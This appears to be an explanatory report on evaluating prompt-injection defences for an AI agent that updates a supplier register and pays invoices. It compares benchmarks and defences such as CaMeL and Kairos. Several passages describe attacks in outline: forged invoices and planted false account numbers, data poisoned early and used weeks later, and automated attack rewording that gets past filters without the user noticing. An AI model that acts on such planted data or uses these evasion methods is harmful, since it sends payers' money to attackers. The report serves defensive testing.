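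In the honest-error round, a test set with a realistic error rate contains too few errors to measure how many get past the gate. If the model misreads one account number in 200, a thousand test emails will contain only about five misreadings. The company therefore needs one set of emails with the natural error rate to measure the workload, and another with hundreds of planted errors to measure the share of errors the gate accepts. It then has to adjust that share for the natural error rate, as with ConsistencyGate's test sets, where half the claims were false.

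Forged emails used in a test should contain false statements rather than instructions, because defences that stop instructions may not stop false statements. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* reports success rates of up to 50.0% for planted data against current defences. Each test also has to continue until the point where the money would be sent. A false number stored on 3 June does no damage until a separate task uses it on 30 June, so a test that resets after every request would miss the damage. *SPA* uses a series of related requests and checks whether later plans retrieve what earlier ones stored.

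Removing a check can show that it does a different job from the one its designers intended, as happened with GAMMA's "reject" verdict. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that holds doubtful actions while the agent carries on, then asks a model to judge them. When the monitor instead refused those actions outright, the share of clean tasks completed fell from 85.1% to 42.7%, but attack success hardly changed. Holding actions therefore made the agent more useful without measurably changing its safety.

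### Counting payments instead of blocked calls

A gate's log records what the gate decided, which may differ from what happened. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), Singh and Srinivasa tested a coding agent that had to upload a status report. A sandbox cut off the agent's network access, and a separate program delivered requests to approved addresses. When an injected instruction added a secret to the report, the program delivered it too, because it checked only the address. The researchers found the leak by reading what the receiving server got. For the supplier agent, the equivalent evidence is the register's contents and the dummy bank's statement.

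Automatic scoring produces both false negatives and false positives. In a follow-up of 72 runs, Singh and Srinivasa's detector missed three leaks. According to Garby and colleagues, a travel test in AgentDojo can count an attack as successful when the agent merely quotes a hotel review containing the attacker's text.

The report should also include runs that nobody could score. In another of Singh and Srinivasa's experiments, a model acting as judge failed in 12 of 80 runs, which they left unscored. A cautious company would also calculate the attack success rate as if every unscored attack had worked.

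### Scores on AgentDojo

AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) simulates banking, Slack, travel and office work, with 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. Each case pairs a user task with an attacker's goal and places instructions for that goal in something the agent will read. Software then checks whether the agent completed the task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. Most published results use one fixed attack text, which presents the attacker's request as an important message.

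Hempel and colleagues ran several defences on the whole benchmark with GPT-4.1:

| Defence | How it works | Clean tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82.7% | 47.0% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as data | 81.7% | 49.2% |
| Injection detector | Screens tool results with a classifier | 40.1% | 9.5% |
| Progent | Has a model write limits on tool calls for each task | 78.2% | 11.5% |
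| CaMeL, with policies | Fixes the plan and checks where values came from | 38.0% | 0.2% |
| Kairos | Holds doubtful actions for a model to judge | 85.1% | 2.7% |

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. In *SecureClaw* (2026), Progent completed 60.8% of clean tasks and CaMeL completed 29.9%, while attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time against Progent and never against CaMeL. Singh and Srinivasa recount that CaMeL's own paper reported 77% of tasks completed, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The models, policies and connecting software can all differ between tests. Hempel and colleagues also had no user present to approve blocked actions, although CaMeL's design allows for such approval.

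The FIDES results from May 2025 are now mainly of historical interest because newer models have changed what the benchmark can measure. Costa and colleagues found that, with policies on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. In *aiAuthZ*, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash resisted all 20 banking attacks without any defence, so a gate could not have reduced the number of successful attacks.

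### What sixteen banking tasks can show

The banking tasks are the closest to the supplier register. Garby and colleagues used them to compare CaMeL with RANDORI, their own agent written in the LLMbda calculus, which rehearses each plan in a simulated world before running it for real. Each agent tried each of the 16 tasks three times with GPT-5.2 and no attacks:

| Agent | Runs completed | Share | 95% interval |
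|---|---|---|---|
| RANDORI | 36 of 48 | 75.0% | 56–94% |
| CaMeL without policies | 32 of 48 | 66.7% | 43–90% |
| CaMeL with policies | 18 of 48 | 37.5% | 11–64% |

The intervals are wide because an agent that completes a task once will usually complete it again. CaMeL with policies is the extreme case. Its interval is so wide that it must have completed 6 tasks on all three tries and failed the other 10 every time. Its 48 runs therefore amount to 16 independent observations, which gives a margin of about 27 points either way. Treating the runs as 48 separate tasks would have given a misleading margin of 14.

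These results don't establish a difference between RANDORI and CaMeL without policies. RANDORI's lead over CaMeL with policies is probably real, but the two agents follow different rules. RANDORI allows a plan to endorse a value from a file, and some tasks require that. Only two attacks succeeded in RANDORI's 1,296 attacked runs across three models, and both exploited this permission. The user had asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. Harlow Paper's forged invoice works the same way, so a payments company would want its gate to hold some of the tasks that RANDORI gets credit for completing.

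### No successful attacks in 291 runs

RANDORI resisted every attack that needed a tool call the user's task would never include. That was 291 runs with each model, made up of three tries at 97 pairs of task and attack. When no attack succeeds in *n* independent cases, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives the highest success rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

```
upper limit = z² / (n + z²),  with z = 1.96

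n = 291:   3.84 / 294.84  ≈  1.3%
n = 97:    3.84 / 100.84  ≈  3.8%
```

Garby and colleagues correctly use 97. Repeating a test shows how much the model's behaviour varies on one email, but little about how it handles a different one. If the gate's code lets a forged invoice through once, it will let that invoice through every time.

RANDORI's two failures, for example, both came from the same pair, with GPT-5.2. That pair was in a harder group of 47, where the user's task already called for the tools the attacker needed. If failures fell at random among that group's 141 runs, the chance of both landing on the same pair would be 2 in 140, or 1.4%.

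Even 97 overstates the number of independent cases, since the pairs combine only 16 tasks with nine attacks. These pairs were also the easier cases, because an agent that plans before it reads will stop most of the attacks without any labels. The 47 harder pairs are a better test of the labels. No attack succeeded on them with the other two models, but with only 47 cases, the upper limit on the attack success rate is still 7.6%. To lower that limit to 1%, the company would need about 380 distinct cases with no successful attacks.

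### Attackers who choose the next case

These limits apply to new attacks drawn from the same source as the test attacks, but a real attacker looks for whatever works. Suppose one wording in a thousand gets past a filter. A test of 97 random wordings has a 91% chance of finding none that do, but an attacker who tries 3,000 has a 95% chance of finding at least one, and can then send it to every company that uses the filter.

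Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, automated such a search. A model rewrites each attack over six rounds, and its only feedback is whether the last version worked. Against an agent using GPT-4o-mini, the filter PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeeded. Ma and colleagues expect rewording not to help against systems such as CaMeL that track sources, provided the systems' policies are right. The same applies to the telephone rule. Attackers would target its policy instead, for example by getting a false telephone number into the supplier's file a month before the invoice.

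Attack success also depends on how much the user leaves open. With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded on 87.5% of tasks where outside content determined what to do, such as "do everything on my to-do list", but on at most 63.9% of tasks where the user named the action. Hempel and colleagues found that the rewritten attacks that still beat Kairos targeted tasks where the user had delegated authority to a document. The company should therefore report its results separately for each kind of request.

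Passing a case once doesn't show that a gate will resist other attacks on it either. In *Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), models wrote new attacks for cases that a defence had already resisted. Of these attacks, 82 succeeded while the agent still completed the user's task, so the user might have noticed nothing. Of those 82, 43 also achieved the attacker's goal against all four of the other defences tested.

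### Tasks whose steps change

AgentDojo favours agents that plan in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. The paper's own benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, all of which require the agent to change its plan. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from an outside source, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first.

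CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of four models, and no attack succeeded. Undefended agents completed between 10% and 60% of the tasks. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and again CaMeL completed no tasks and no attack succeeded. CaMeL did pass 13 of 28 cases in their separate check of usefulness, so the software was running.

CaMeL's zero on AgentDyn is therefore well supported, but it follows almost directly from the choice of tasks. CaMeL writes its whole plan before it reads anything, and such a plan is not enough for any AgentDyn task. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of their AgentDyn comparison for this reason. Li and colleagues also told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because agents otherwise kept stopping to ask, so Jiang and colleagues describe the zero as a result of automated evaluation.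 A user could approve a blocked payment, but that would not add the steps missing from the plan.

Later work on CaMeL has not closed this gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues, including Ilia Shumailov, who co-wrote the original paper, developed a version for several agents and tested it on an extension of AgentDojo and an industrial benchmark. It reduces usefulness less as models improve, but each agent still fixes its plan in advance. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents need a secure way to revise both plans and policies during a task.

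Kairos lets the agent keep planning and checks its actions instead. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o, it completed 51.7% of clean tasks, compared with 53.3% for the undefended agent, and cut the attack success rate from 37.8% to 1.7%. That low rate may overstate the protection, since Li and colleagues describe their attacks as relatively weak against the latest models.

Updating the register from an email is closer to an AgentDojo task, and finding out why a payment failed is closer to an AgentDyn one. The company can sort a few months of past requests into these two kinds to see how much of its work a fixed plan would cover.

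### What the gate costs

| Cost | What to record | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Time from an email's arrival to a verdict, with held claims listed separately | Kairos adds about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation, apart from the time its judging model takes |
| Extra model calls | Tokens and money per completed task | Kairos uses 17.7% more tokens in clean runs and 33.6% more under attack; CaMeL uses about 2.7 times as many as an ordinary agent |
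| True claims refused | Share held and share rejected, for each field | Kairos's judging model refused one legitimate action across AgentDojo's clean tasks |
| Questions to people | Number per hundred emails, minutes spent, and how often the answer changed the outcome | Kairos's rules released 83% of actions in AgentDojo's clean runs; a person could judge the rest instead of a model |

Cost per attempt can mislead if agents complete different shares of their tasks. Zingrillo and colleagues ran COBRA, their computer-use agent, on 361 tasks. With GPT-5 as planner and a small model reading the screen, it completed 36.8% of them at $0.33 per attempt, or about $0.90 per completed task. With Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles, it completed 38.8% at $0.63 per attempt, or about $1.62 per completed task.

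The loss of usefulness from held actions also adds up within a task. On AgentDyn, tasks that continued past one held action under Kairos kept 90% of their usefulness, but those that continued past two or more kept 62%. A test with a single doubtful field in every email would not show this.

Some refusals of true claims are easy to fix. Singh and Srinivasa tried a rule that allowed an upload only if it exactly matched the approved text. In 12 runs, the rule blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both harmless uploads that differed from the approved text only in formatting. In a four-run follow-up, a version that ignored those formatting differences allowed the harmless uploads and still blocked the attacks.

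The company should keep results on clean tasks separate from the attack results. Hempel and colleagues rank defences by multiplying the share of clean tasks completed by the share of attacks that fail. A gate that completes 90% of tasks and accepts one forged account number in ten scores 81%, while a gate that completes 80% and accepts none scores 80%. The first gate ranks higher, but a company that pays £18,400 invoices would choose the second.

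Neither the tests by Hempel and colleagues nor those by Li and colleagues included people, although the telephone rule depends on them. The company can mix false account numbers into its employees' ordinary queue and record how many they approve, how long each call takes and which telephone number they dial.
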